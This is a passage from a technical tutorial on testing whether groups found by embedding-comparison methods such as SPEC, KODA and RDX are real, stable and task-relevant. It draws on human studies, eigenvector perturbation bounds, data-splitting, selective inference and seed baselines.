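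The last kind of check is a two-dimensional map of each model's embeddings. As noted earlier, these maps are almost bound to show some contrast for groups selected in this way. Most use t-SNE or UMAP, which mainly try to keep near neighbours together. Jalali and colleagues got the same contrast with a third method, PaCMAP. All three methods start from the same embeddings, so their agreement mainly shows that the contrast isn't a quirk of one mapping method. Jalali and colleagues also plotted the distances within each group, which is a more direct check. Wu and colleagues drew their maps from 50 representative inputs per group, and leaving out the doubtful members makes a group look more distinct than it is.

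### New inputs of the same kind

A stronger test has to bring in something that the search did not use, and new inputs are the cheapest option. If a group seems to consist of black cats, someone can collect 100 new photographs of black cats and 100 of other cats, then compute the average similarities in both models. The results might be:

| Photographs compared | Similarity in A | Similarity in B |
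|---|---|---|
| Original group, with each other | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| New black cats, with each other | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| New black cats, with other cats | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The gap between the models has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.35, as expected after a search that favours large gaps, but most of it remains. The last row shows that A separates black cats from other cats and B hardly does. If the new black cats had a similarity of 0.40 in A, the original gap would have come mostly from the particular photographs in the group.

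The new photographs have to come from a source that doesn't depend on A or B. SPEC's eigenvectors can give a weight to any new input, but using those weights to choose the photographs would make the test circular again, because the weight is high for inputs that resemble the group in A and don't resemble it in B.

### Judging groups blind

New inputs help only if someone can tell what the group has in common. That is partly a human judgment, and people easily find patterns in random collections. A fair test therefore mixes the difference groups with random sets of inputs and ordinary clusters from A alone, without telling the judges which is which. The random sets show how often people see a theme where there is none. The clusters from A show whether the difference groups are at least as coherent as groups found using only one model.

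One can test whether a group is coherent, without relying on how confident people feel, by showing a judge nine of its members and two more images, only one of which is a member, and asking which belongs. A judge who guesses will be right half the time. If judges are right 80% of the time on difference groups and on A's clusters, but only 50% of the time on random sets, then the difference groups are coherent. This doesn't show that B lacks those groups, so the measurement on new inputs is still needed.

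The papers on SPEC, KODA and RDX rely mainly on their authors' interpretation of the images. Kondapaneni and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe the grids of maples and of crows and ravens, and found its descriptions clear and reasonable. They didn't give it any random grids, so we can't tell whether it would have described an arbitrary set of birds just as clearly.

### A human evaluation of slice discovery

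*Where Does My Model Underperform?* reports a more rigorous test of slice discovery, which measured whether people who look at a slice can correctly say where a model fails. The researchers trained an image network on MS-COCO and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They used 60 slices, 12 for each kind of object: four from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot and four random sets of images in which the network had missed the object.

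The 15 participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing the source. For each slice, they looked at the top 20 images, with the network's errors marked. They wrote a description of a group on which the network does worse, ticked the images that fitted it and rated how hard the description was to write. Three people saw each slice, and the participants wrote 180 descriptions in total.

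To test each description, the researchers then used CLIP to rank images by how well they matched it, and labelled up to 40 true matches by hand. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of 100 images of the same kind of object. They found at least 15 matching images, enough for the test, for 136 of the descriptions.

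| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's was not, although the three ranked in the same order at every accuracy threshold the researchers tried. Random controls are useful because people could find a description that fitted almost nine of 20 random errors, as the last column shows.

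Descriptions that fitted more of the images were not more likely to be correct. The correlation was 0.06, and 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, against 61% of all the descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot slices. People also disagreed about what they saw. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of these slices (one was "broccoli on pizza"), and all three descriptions differed for 30%.

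Coherence probably failed as a guide because a slice can be an unrepresentative sample of the concept it suggests. Suppose the dataset has 400 photographs of trains at night, and the network finds the train in 80% of them, the same rate as by day, which leaves 80 errors. A method that looks for similar images with many errors can return 20 night photographs with 16 errors among them. A person would reasonably label this slice "trains at night", even though the network does no worse on night photographs overall than on day ones.

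The study is small, with one network and one type of participant, and the 136 descriptions aren't independent because several people described the same slices. But the problem it found doesn't depend on the study's details, and difference groups can have the same problem. For example, SPEC might return 20 black cats that are close together in A and scattered in B, even though black cats in general are equally close together in both models.

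### Testing the name on everything it fits

The remedy is to name the group, collect every input that fits the name, and measure the models on all of them. Simple searches often miss many of these inputs. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. A longer list of phrases such as "far from" and "neighborhood", written after close inspection of the reviews, found only 65%.

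Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, present a tool called SemSlicer that uses language models to collect the full concept. It works on text, in these steps:

1. The user supplies a criterion, such as "Muslim". SemSlicer turns it into a yes/no question, "Is the text related to Muslim?", either from a template or by asking a language model for a better wording. A person can edit the question.
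2. It picks eight example texts. To make them varied, it can divide the dataset into eight clusters and take one text from each.
3. A strong language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments) answers the question for the eight examples. If nearly all the answers are the same, SemSlicer can generate artificial examples to balance them.
4. A smaller and cheaper model receives the question and the examples, and answers the question for every text in the dataset. The texts with the answer "yes" form the slice.

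Yang and colleagues tested this on 26 slices with known members. They scored it by F1, which is high only if most of the selected texts belong to the slice and most of the slice's texts are selected. The best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%, and the average rose to 75.9% when a person helped with the question. The automatic version identified all seven slices on which the classifiers under test did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. For 6,000 online comments, it cost about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

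SemSlicer performed much worse on some slices, such as comments about men, where the automatic version scored 29.8%. Some apparent errors came from faulty human labels, though. Yang and colleagues inspected 40 texts that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake in four low-scoring slices, and judged that 24 belonged there.

Mistakes in collecting a group's members weaken a real difference between two models but rarely create a false one. Suppose pairs of true members have an average similarity of 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, and all other pairs average 0.2 in both. If only 70% of the collected texts are true members, about half of the pairs (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) consist of two true members. The average similarity is then 0.49 in A and 0.25 in B, so the gap falls from 0.50 to 0.24. Mistakes can create a false difference if they follow a pattern that one model tracks more closely than the other.

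For pictures, a model that answers questions about images could replace the language model. Ranking images by CLIP similarity to the name, as the slice study did, is risky if CLIP is one of the two models being compared, because CLIP places the top images near the same words and so probably near each other. The collection method should not depend on A or B.

A good test also compares the name with other names that fit the group. Nine pictures of black cats also fit "dark photographs" and "cats with yellow eyes". Collecting black dogs, black cats in bright light and yellow-eyed cats of other colours would show which name predicts where A forms a group and B doesn't. The right name may not be the obvious one. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalance between the genders,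 and a second run with "power imbalance" as the criterion fitted much better. Anyone who revises a name after seeing the results should test the new name on data they didn't use to revise it.

### Does the group matter for a task?

A group can pass all these tests without affecting anything the models are used for. To look for such an effect, Wu and colleagues used KODA to select captioned photographs from MS-COCO, then measured how well CLIP and SigLIP matched images to captions on this subset and on the full set. The scores are recall at 1, 5 and 10, the percentages of cases in which the correct match ranks first, in the top five or in the top ten.

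| Measure | CLIP, full set | SigLIP, full set | SigLIP's lead | CLIP, subset | SigLIP, subset | SigLIP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text, recall at 1 | 32.64 | 42.64 | 10.0 | 18 | 34 | 16 |
| Image to text, recall at 5 | 57.88 | 68.32 | 10.4 | 44 | 68 | 24 |
| Image to text, recall at 10 | 68.10 | 77.98 | 9.9 | 55 | 78 | 23 |
| Text to image, recall at 1 | 28.60 | 41.86 | 13.3 | 19 | 35 | 16 |
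| Text to image, recall at 5 | 53.04 | 66.42 | 13.4 | 46 | 62 | 16 |
| Text to image, recall at 10 | 64.46 | 76.22 | 11.8 | 56 | 73 | 17 |

This test is much less circular than the others, because KODA never compares an image with its own caption. The selection therefore doesn't guarantee that either model will do better at retrieval. SigLIP's lead grew on all six measures.

The difficulty is the size of the subset, which Wu and colleagues don't state. All 12 scores on it are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 pairs, since a set of 200 would almost certainly have produced some halves. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the lead in image-to-text recall at 1 is

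$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18\times 0.82}{100}+\frac{0.34\times 0.66}{100}}\approx 0.061$$

or about 6 points. The increase from 10 to 16 points is therefore only one standard error, which chance could easily produce. (The formula treats the two models' successes as unrelated. The true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 7 points, depending on how often both succeed on the same pairs.) The increases at recall at 5 and 10 are about two standard errors. They are better evidence, but they are also the largest of six results from the same pairs. About 400 pairs would bring the standard error for recall at 1 down to 3 points.

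The subset is also harder for both models, and the weaker model's performance may drop more on any hard photographs. To rule this out, one could compare the subset with other captioned photographs that are equally hard for SigLIP but that KODA did not select. If CLIP trailed SigLIP by just as much on those, the difference groups would not explain the gap.

Kondapaneni and colleagues found that only some of RDX's groups matched a difference in classification, as the maples did. The classifier using the wildlife-tuned CLIP was more accurate overall, at 79.6% against 75.2% for the original. It classified eight silver maples in the grid correctly, against four for the original, and seven of nine sugar maples, against five. But if the two classifiers were equally good on such pictures and their errors were unrelated, a gap at least as large as eight to four would appear about 13% of the time.

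A difference can be real even if it doesn't affect classification. In a comparison of DINO and DINOv2 on photographs of mittens, socks and Christmas stockings, RDX found that DINOv2 had separate groups for horizontal mittens and for upright pairs. Orientation doesn't distinguish a mitten from a sock, so these groups probably contribute little to DINOv2's higher accuracy on those classes (96.5%, against 93.3% for DINO). They would matter in image search, where a picture of a horizontal mitten might return mostly other horizontal ones.

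Orientation is also easy to change, so we can test the name more directly. If orientation is what separates the two groups, rotating a photograph of a horizontal mitten by 90 degrees should move its embedding towards the upright group in DINOv2 and much less in DINO. Shah and colleagues similarly added spider webs and polka dots to pictures and measured how the predictions changed.

Most groups have no such switch, so the best option is to run the task on every input that fits the group's name. Kondapaneni and colleagues describe the silver maple grid as young, bushy trees around rocks and water. If 80 of the 500 silver maples in the dataset fit that description, running both classifiers on all 80 would give a much more reliable answer than using only the nine pictures in the grid.

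## Testing whether the same group would be found again

Running the same search twice can return different groups, even though neither model has changed. Six things can alter the result:

| What varies | How to vary it on purpose | What it may mean if the group disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of inputs | Search random halves of the reference set | The group is small or nearly tied with another |
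| The random Fourier features | Repeat the search with new draws | There are too few draws |
| The bandwidth, and thresholds such as KODA's ε | Multiply both bandwidths by 0.7 and 1.4, and try several limits | The group exists only at one scale |
| The number of groups requested | Ask for 5, 10 and 20 | The method merges or splits groups to reach the number |
| The layer | Use a neighbouring layer in each model | The difference belongs to a layer, not to the whole model |
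| The training seed | Compare other training runs | The difference belongs to one run |

The search should find the same group again with a new sample and with new random features, because these only add noise. The other changes partly alter what the search looks for, so a group that appears at one bandwidth but not at twice that bandwidth may still be real at the finer scale.

The number of groups matters most for RDX, which divides all the inputs into m + 1 clusters, so changing m can change every group. With SPEC and KODA, asking for more groups only adds directions to the end of the list.

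### Near-ties between groups

Suppose two difference groups have eigenvalues of 0.050 and 0.049. A new sample or new random features will change the difference matrix slightly, and the top eigenvector may turn into a mixture of the two groups. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an eigenvector can turn. In the form that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, describe as typical in statistics,

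$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\hat\Lambda-\Lambda\|_2}{g}$$

Here Λ is the original matrix, Λ̂ is the disturbed one, and θ is the angle between the old and new eigenvectors. The numerator is the size of the disturbance, measured by its eigenvalue of largest magnitude. The gap g is the distance from the eigenvector's eigenvalue in Λ to the nearest of the other eigenvalues of Λ̂.

If the disturbance is 0.002 and the gap is 0.02, the sine is at most 0.1, so at most 1% of the eigenvector's squared weight can move to other directions. If the gap is 0.001, the bound is 2, so the theorem gives no limit, because a sine can't exceed 1.

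The gap g is awkward to use because it depends on the eigenvalues of both matrices, and we usually have only one of the matrices. Yu and colleagues prove a version that needs the eigenvalues of only one matrix, but its bound is twice as large, or 0.2 in the first case. The two matrices are interchangeable in this version, so we can use the gaps between the eigenvalues we observe.

A small calculation shows the blending. Suppose the disturbance adds a link of 0.002 between the two groups. If we consider only the weight on each group, the matrix is

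$$\begin{pmatrix}0.050 & 0.002\\ 0.002 & 0.049\end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector has 62% of its squared weight on the first group and 38% on the second. Someone looking at the top images would see images from both groups and might mistake them for one. If the second eigenvalue were 0.030 instead of 0.049, the split would be 99% to 1%.

Although the two eigenvectors rotate a lot, the plane they span hardly moves. If the next eigenvalue is 0.020, the sine of the largest angle between the old and new planes is at most about 0.07. The appendix of *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the original theorem concerns the whole subspace to avoid trouble with repeated eigenvalues. Zhao, Xue and Sun (2023), in *On uniform consistency of spectral embeddings*, note that the top eigenvalues are often close together, with a large gap below them. The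 individual eigenvectors are then hard to estimate, but the subspace they span is easy to estimate.

It therefore makes sense to compare the spans of several directions. If the columns of V are p directions from one run and the columns of V̂ are p directions from another run on the same inputs, the singular values s₁, …, s_p of VᵀV̂ are the cosines of the angles between the two spans. The distance between the spans is

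$$d(V,\hat V)=\sqrt{p-\sum_{i=1}^{p}s_i^2}$$

Suppose the first run returns two groups as separate directions, g₁ and g₂, and the second returns (g₁ + g₂)/√2 and (g₁ − g₂)/√2. Both pairs span the same subspace, so both singular values are 1 and the distance is 0. Comparing the directions one at a time would suggest poor agreement, because each cosine has a magnitude of only 0.71.

Clustering the inputs by their weights in the two mixed directions can also recover the groups. Members of the first group have positive weights in both directions, while members of the second have a positive weight in one and a negative weight in the other. A large gap in the eigenvalues is a sensible place to cut off the list of directions.

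### What the published guarantees are worth at working sizes

The SPEC and KODA papers both prove bounds on how much error can affect their results. For random Fourier features, Jalali and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − α,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl\|\Lambda\hat v_i-\hat\lambda_i\hat v_i\bigr\|^2 \le \frac{128\,\ln(3/\alpha)}{m}$$

Each term measures how far an estimated direction is from being an exact eigenvector of the true matrix. With the usual setting of m = 2,000 draws and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.26. A tight group that contains 5% of the inputs and that B scatters has an eigenvalue of about 0.05. The square of that is 0.0025, and the bound is about 100 times larger. Lowering the bound to 0.0025 would take around 210,000 draws, and the matrix Γ would have 840,000 rows.

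Meaningless directions can satisfy the same bound. If we replace the estimated eigenvectors with any n perpendicular directions and set all their eigenvalues to 0, the sum equals the average squared difference between the two models' similarities. This average is below 0.26 whenever the similarities typically differ by less than about 0.5.

Even a much smaller bound would not rule out blending, because an equal mixture of the two groups with eigenvalues 0.050 and 0.049 satisfies the eigenvector equation to within 0.0005.

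The actual error is usually far smaller than the bound. With 2,000 draws, the sum is typically about 0.0005. Its square root, 0.022, is an upper limit on the disturbance in the Davis–Kahan theorem. This limit is larger than the eigenvalue of a group containing 1% of the inputs, so it doesn't show whether small groups are stable. Even with 3,000 draws, the groups found on MS-COCO were inconsistent.

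KODA's theorem concerns the sample of inputs. Wu and colleagues compare a matrix M̂ computed from n inputs with the matrix M that an unlimited supply of inputs would give. M̂ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as (K_A − λK_B)/n. With probability at least 1 − α,

$$\|\hat M-M\|_2 \le 12\,\max(1,\lambda)\left(\frac{d_A+d_B}{n}\right)^{1/4}\left(1+\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}\right)$$

Their usual 3,000 draws give 6,000 features for each model, or 12,000 in total. For the 15,000 animal faces of AFHQ, with λ at most 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 31, but the two matrices can't differ by more than 4 because neither can have a norm above 2. Lowering the bound to 2 would take about 870 million inputs. Lowering it to 0.01, roughly the level needed to apply the Davis–Kahan theorem with a gap of 0.02, would take more than 10¹⁸.

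Much of the looseness comes from the step of the proof that involves a matrix square root. Wu and colleagues first show that the covariance matrix of all the features is accurate to within 0.11 in this case, however many features there are. Bounding the error in its square root turns 0.11 into about 10, and looser constants raise that to 31. The theorem shows that the error eventually vanishes as the reference set grows, but its bound is too loose to be useful for 15,000 images.

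Such loose bounds don't mean that the groups are unstable. They mean that someone has to measure the stability.

### Splitting the data

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews ways to measure whether a clustering method gives similar results on different samples from the same source. Some compare the clusters in overlapping subsamples, and others compare disjoint ones. Overlapping subsamples can make the results look stable merely because they share most of their data. Very small subsamples have the opposite problem, since they may destroy the structure one is looking for. Two random halves are a reasonable compromise for difference groups, but a group of 20 inputs will have only about ten members in each half.

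The two halves contain different inputs, so a group found in one has no members in the other. To compare the groups, we first have to extend each one to the other half. The eigenvectors of SPEC make this easy. If v is an eigenvector found on n inputs with eigenvalue μ, the weight of a new input x is

$$v(x)=\frac{1}{n\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\bigl[k_A(x,x_i)-k_B(x,x_i)\bigr]$$

A new input gets a large weight if it resembles the group's members in A but not in B. You can compute the same weight without going back to the first half by using the feature-space eigenvector w from the earlier algorithm. The weight is a·w_A + b·w_B, where a and b are the new input's features in the two models. With random Fourier features, this requires keeping the random draws from the first half.

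In the six-image example, w is (3, 0, −1, −1, −1, 0), and images 1 to 3 each have a weight of 2. A new image that A places with images 1 to 3 and B places far from everything gets a weight of 3. If B instead places it on top of image 1, its weight is 2. If A places it with images 4 to 6 and B places it far from everything, its weight is 0.

The whole procedure is:

1. Split the reference set in half at random, keeping near-duplicates in the same half.
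2. Search each half separately, setting the bandwidths again each time.
3. Use the formula to give every input in the second half a weight for each group found in the first half. If a group had 150 members, select the 150 inputs with the largest weights.
4. Calculate the Jaccard similarity between each of these carried groups and each group found directly in the second half. Pair them one to one so that the total overlap is as large as possible.
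5. Do the same in the other direction.
6. Repeat with 50 random splits, and report how often each group from the full reference set has a match in both directions.

For example, suppose a carried group has 150 members, the group found directly has 140, and they share 110. Their Jaccard similarity is 110/180, or 0.61. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from a half containing 7,500 inputs, would share about three members and have a similarity of about 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 for counting a match is therefore far above chance.

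Matching groups by shared members is better than matching them by size rank. Suppose two tight groups have 165 and 150 members among 15,000 inputs. In about one in five random halves of the inputs, the group of 150 will have at least as many members as the group of 165, so their order can change even though both groups are present in every half.

Suppose black cats recur in 47 of 50 splits, black-and-white cats in 28 and dimly lit faces in 4. The black cats are clearly repeatable, and the dimly lit faces probably aren't worth naming. The next step for the black-and-white cats is to check whether the other 22 splits returned mixtures of the two kinds of cat. If the joint span of the two directions is stable, the lower count comes from a near-tie between them, not a missing group. The counts aren't probabilities, because all 50 splits reuse the same 15,000 photographs.

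RDX has no formula for new inputs because it uses ranks. Von Luxburg describes the general solution of training a classifier on the clusters in one half of the data and using its predictions as labels in the other half, though it isn't clear what bias this introduces.

A stable result can also be wrong. In von Luxburg's example, the data contain three clusters, two of them close together, and K-means has to return two clusters. With enough data it merges the close pair every time, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. Difference groups can fail in the same way. In the earlier case where matching the top eigenvalues made eight shared groups look like difference groups, every random half would reproduce all eight. Splitting the data reveals errors due to chance, but not errors in the set-up that affect both halves.

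A group can also recur without a clear boundary. For example, if shapes vary smoothly from square to round, both halves may yield a group of the roundest ones, even though no gap separates them from the rest.

### Why the same data can't also test the group

An ordinary test of whether a group differs from the other inputs will give a badly wrong p-value if it uses the data that defined the group. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrate this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* by drawing 100 points from a single two-dimensional bell curve with no groups in it. They apply a clustering algorithm that returns three clusters, pick two at random and test whether their averages differ. Across 2,000 such datasets, the ordinary test finds differences far more often than it should, because the algorithm has already put points with different values into different clusters.

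Biologists face this problem when they cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Gao and colleagues point to a function in Seurat, a widely used software package for such data, that doesn't account for using the same data for both steps.

Splitting the data doesn't by itself solve the problem. Suppose we draw numbers from a standard normal distribution, and an algorithm divides the first half of them at 0 into a low and a high cluster. We then assign 50 numbers from the second half to these clusters and compare the averages. The low numbers average about −0.8 and the high ones about 0.8, so with 25 in each cluster the difference is 5.6 standard errors. The p-value is around 2 in 100 million, even though there are no groups. This happens because we used the second half's values both to assign the numbers to clusters and to compare the clusters.

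The same applies to the split procedure for difference groups, because choosing new inputs by their weight v(x) is circular. Overlap between separately found groups is evidence that the search gives repeatable results, but testing whether the gap is significant still requires inputs chosen independently of both models.

Gao and colleagues change the p-value so that it covers only datasets that would have produced these same two clusters. It is the share of those datasets that would show a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal. To calculate it, they imagine moving the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their centres, work out at which distances the algorithm would still return the same clusters, and include only those distances.

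Suppose the data have two dimensions, the centres are 3 standard errors apart, and the algorithm would return these clusters only at distances of 2.8 or more. The ordinary p-value is

$$P(D\ge 3)=e^{-3^2/2}=0.011$$

The corrected one is

$$P(D\ge 3\mid D\ge 2.8)=e^{-(3^2-2.8^2)/2}=0.56$$

So a result that looked significant is entirely ordinary for clusters found in this way.

This correction isn't yet available for SPEC or KODA. It assumes independent observations with normally distributed noise of the same known size in every direction, although Gao and colleagues also discuss unknown noise levels. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) covers more general noise. But the selection event would also differ for difference groups, because the groups are chosen using an eigenvector of a difference matrix. Wu and colleagues list stronger statistical guarantees for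 interpreting groups as future work.

### Choosing what to compare the result with

A search for difference groups should be tested against the assumption that the two models are the same apart from noise. Researchers often judge a result by comparing it with results from shuffled data. The obvious shuffle here is to assign B's embeddings to the wrong inputs, which reorders the rows and columns of K_B. But this destroys any relation between the models, so it tests whether they have anything in common.

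Suppose A represents 1,000 inputs as ten tight groups of 100. B does the same, except that the members of one group have an average similarity of only 0.5. The top eigenvalue of the difference matrix is about 0.05. After shuffling, B scatters the members of all ten of A's groups, and the top eigenvalue is about 0.1. The real eigenvalue is only half as large as the shuffled one, so a test against shuffled data would miss the difference.

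Von Luxburg also describes shuffling each feature separately across the inputs, which produces data without clusters. Applying this to A is a useful test of whether A forms groups at all, but it doesn't show that B lacks them.

Comparing A with itself, using two independent sets of draws, gives a baseline for the error due to random Fourier features and takes little compute. The true difference matrix is zero, so any nonzero eigenvalue is approximation error. If the largest one is 0.004, groups with eigenvalues near or below that value in the real comparison could come from the draws.

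The most useful baseline compares two training runs that differ only in the random seed. Such runs also disagree, as the image classifiers did in Kolling and colleagues' experiment. Shah and colleagues average over many runs to remove the effect of the seed.

Suppose we train model A five times with different seeds and search each ordered pair of runs for groups that the first run forms and the second doesn't. This gives 20 comparisons. If their top eigenvalues range from 0.010 to 0.018, a group that differs between A and B with an eigenvalue of 0.05 is well outside that range, but one with an eigenvalue of 0.015 could be due to the seed alone.

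We can also test a particular group directly. Suppose we found the group by comparing one run of A with one run of B, and we have four more runs of each. We calculate the group's average similarity in each of these eight runs. If the values range from 0.75 to 0.82 for A and from 0.25 to 0.40 for B, the difference comes from the recipes. If the recipes made no difference, all four values for A would exceed all four for B only once in 70 times. We leave out the original two runs because the search chose the group for its high similarity in one and low similarity in the other.

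A group that fails this test may still reflect a real difference between the two original models, but it isn't evidence about their architecture, data or training objective. For example, a claim that training on captions makes a model sort dogs by posture would need a group that passes.

Neither Jalali and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report a baseline comparing models trained with the same recipe. The main obstacle is compute, because few people can train CLIP several times. OpenCLIP is an imperfect substitute for a second CLIP run because it was trained on different data, so using it would probably exaggerate the effect of the seed. Training several small models with each recipe is more practical, although small models may vary more or less between seeds than large ones.

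### How seeds change feature dictionaries

Results from feature-based methods also vary because the dictionary depends on a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights.

The Hungarian algorithm paired the features of two dictionaries one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

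Dictionaries of 32,768 features trained on the small language model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. Features shared by more dictionaries were easier to interpret on average, but a single training run still misses many interpretable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

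Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than ones using TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input. If the same is true of crosscoders, BatchTopK features may be less repeatable than L1 features, even though BatchTopK avoids many of the false exclusive features that Minder and colleagues found with L1.

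These results concern single models, but they also matter when comparing two. If one crosscoder has a feature for black cats that is exclusive to A and a second crosscoder doesn't, the only reason may be that the crosscoders were trained with different seeds. Failing to find an exclusive feature in a single run is equally weak evidence that none exists. Jiralerspong and Bricken's narrower political features, for instance, didn't appear in every run.

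To match difference groups between runs, it is better to compare sets of inputs than feature vectors. Suppose one run learns a single feature for black cats, and another learns separate features for black cats indoors and outdoors. Both narrow features may have a cosine below 0.7 with the broad one, so all three could count as unmatched. But together, the narrow features activate on largely the same photographs as the broad one. Training three or more crosscoders and calculating the overlap between the sets of inputs that activate their features, including unions of two or three sets, would show that the group recurs.

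The runs also need to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection. Features may therefore match across those autoencoders partly because the autoencoders started from the same weights.
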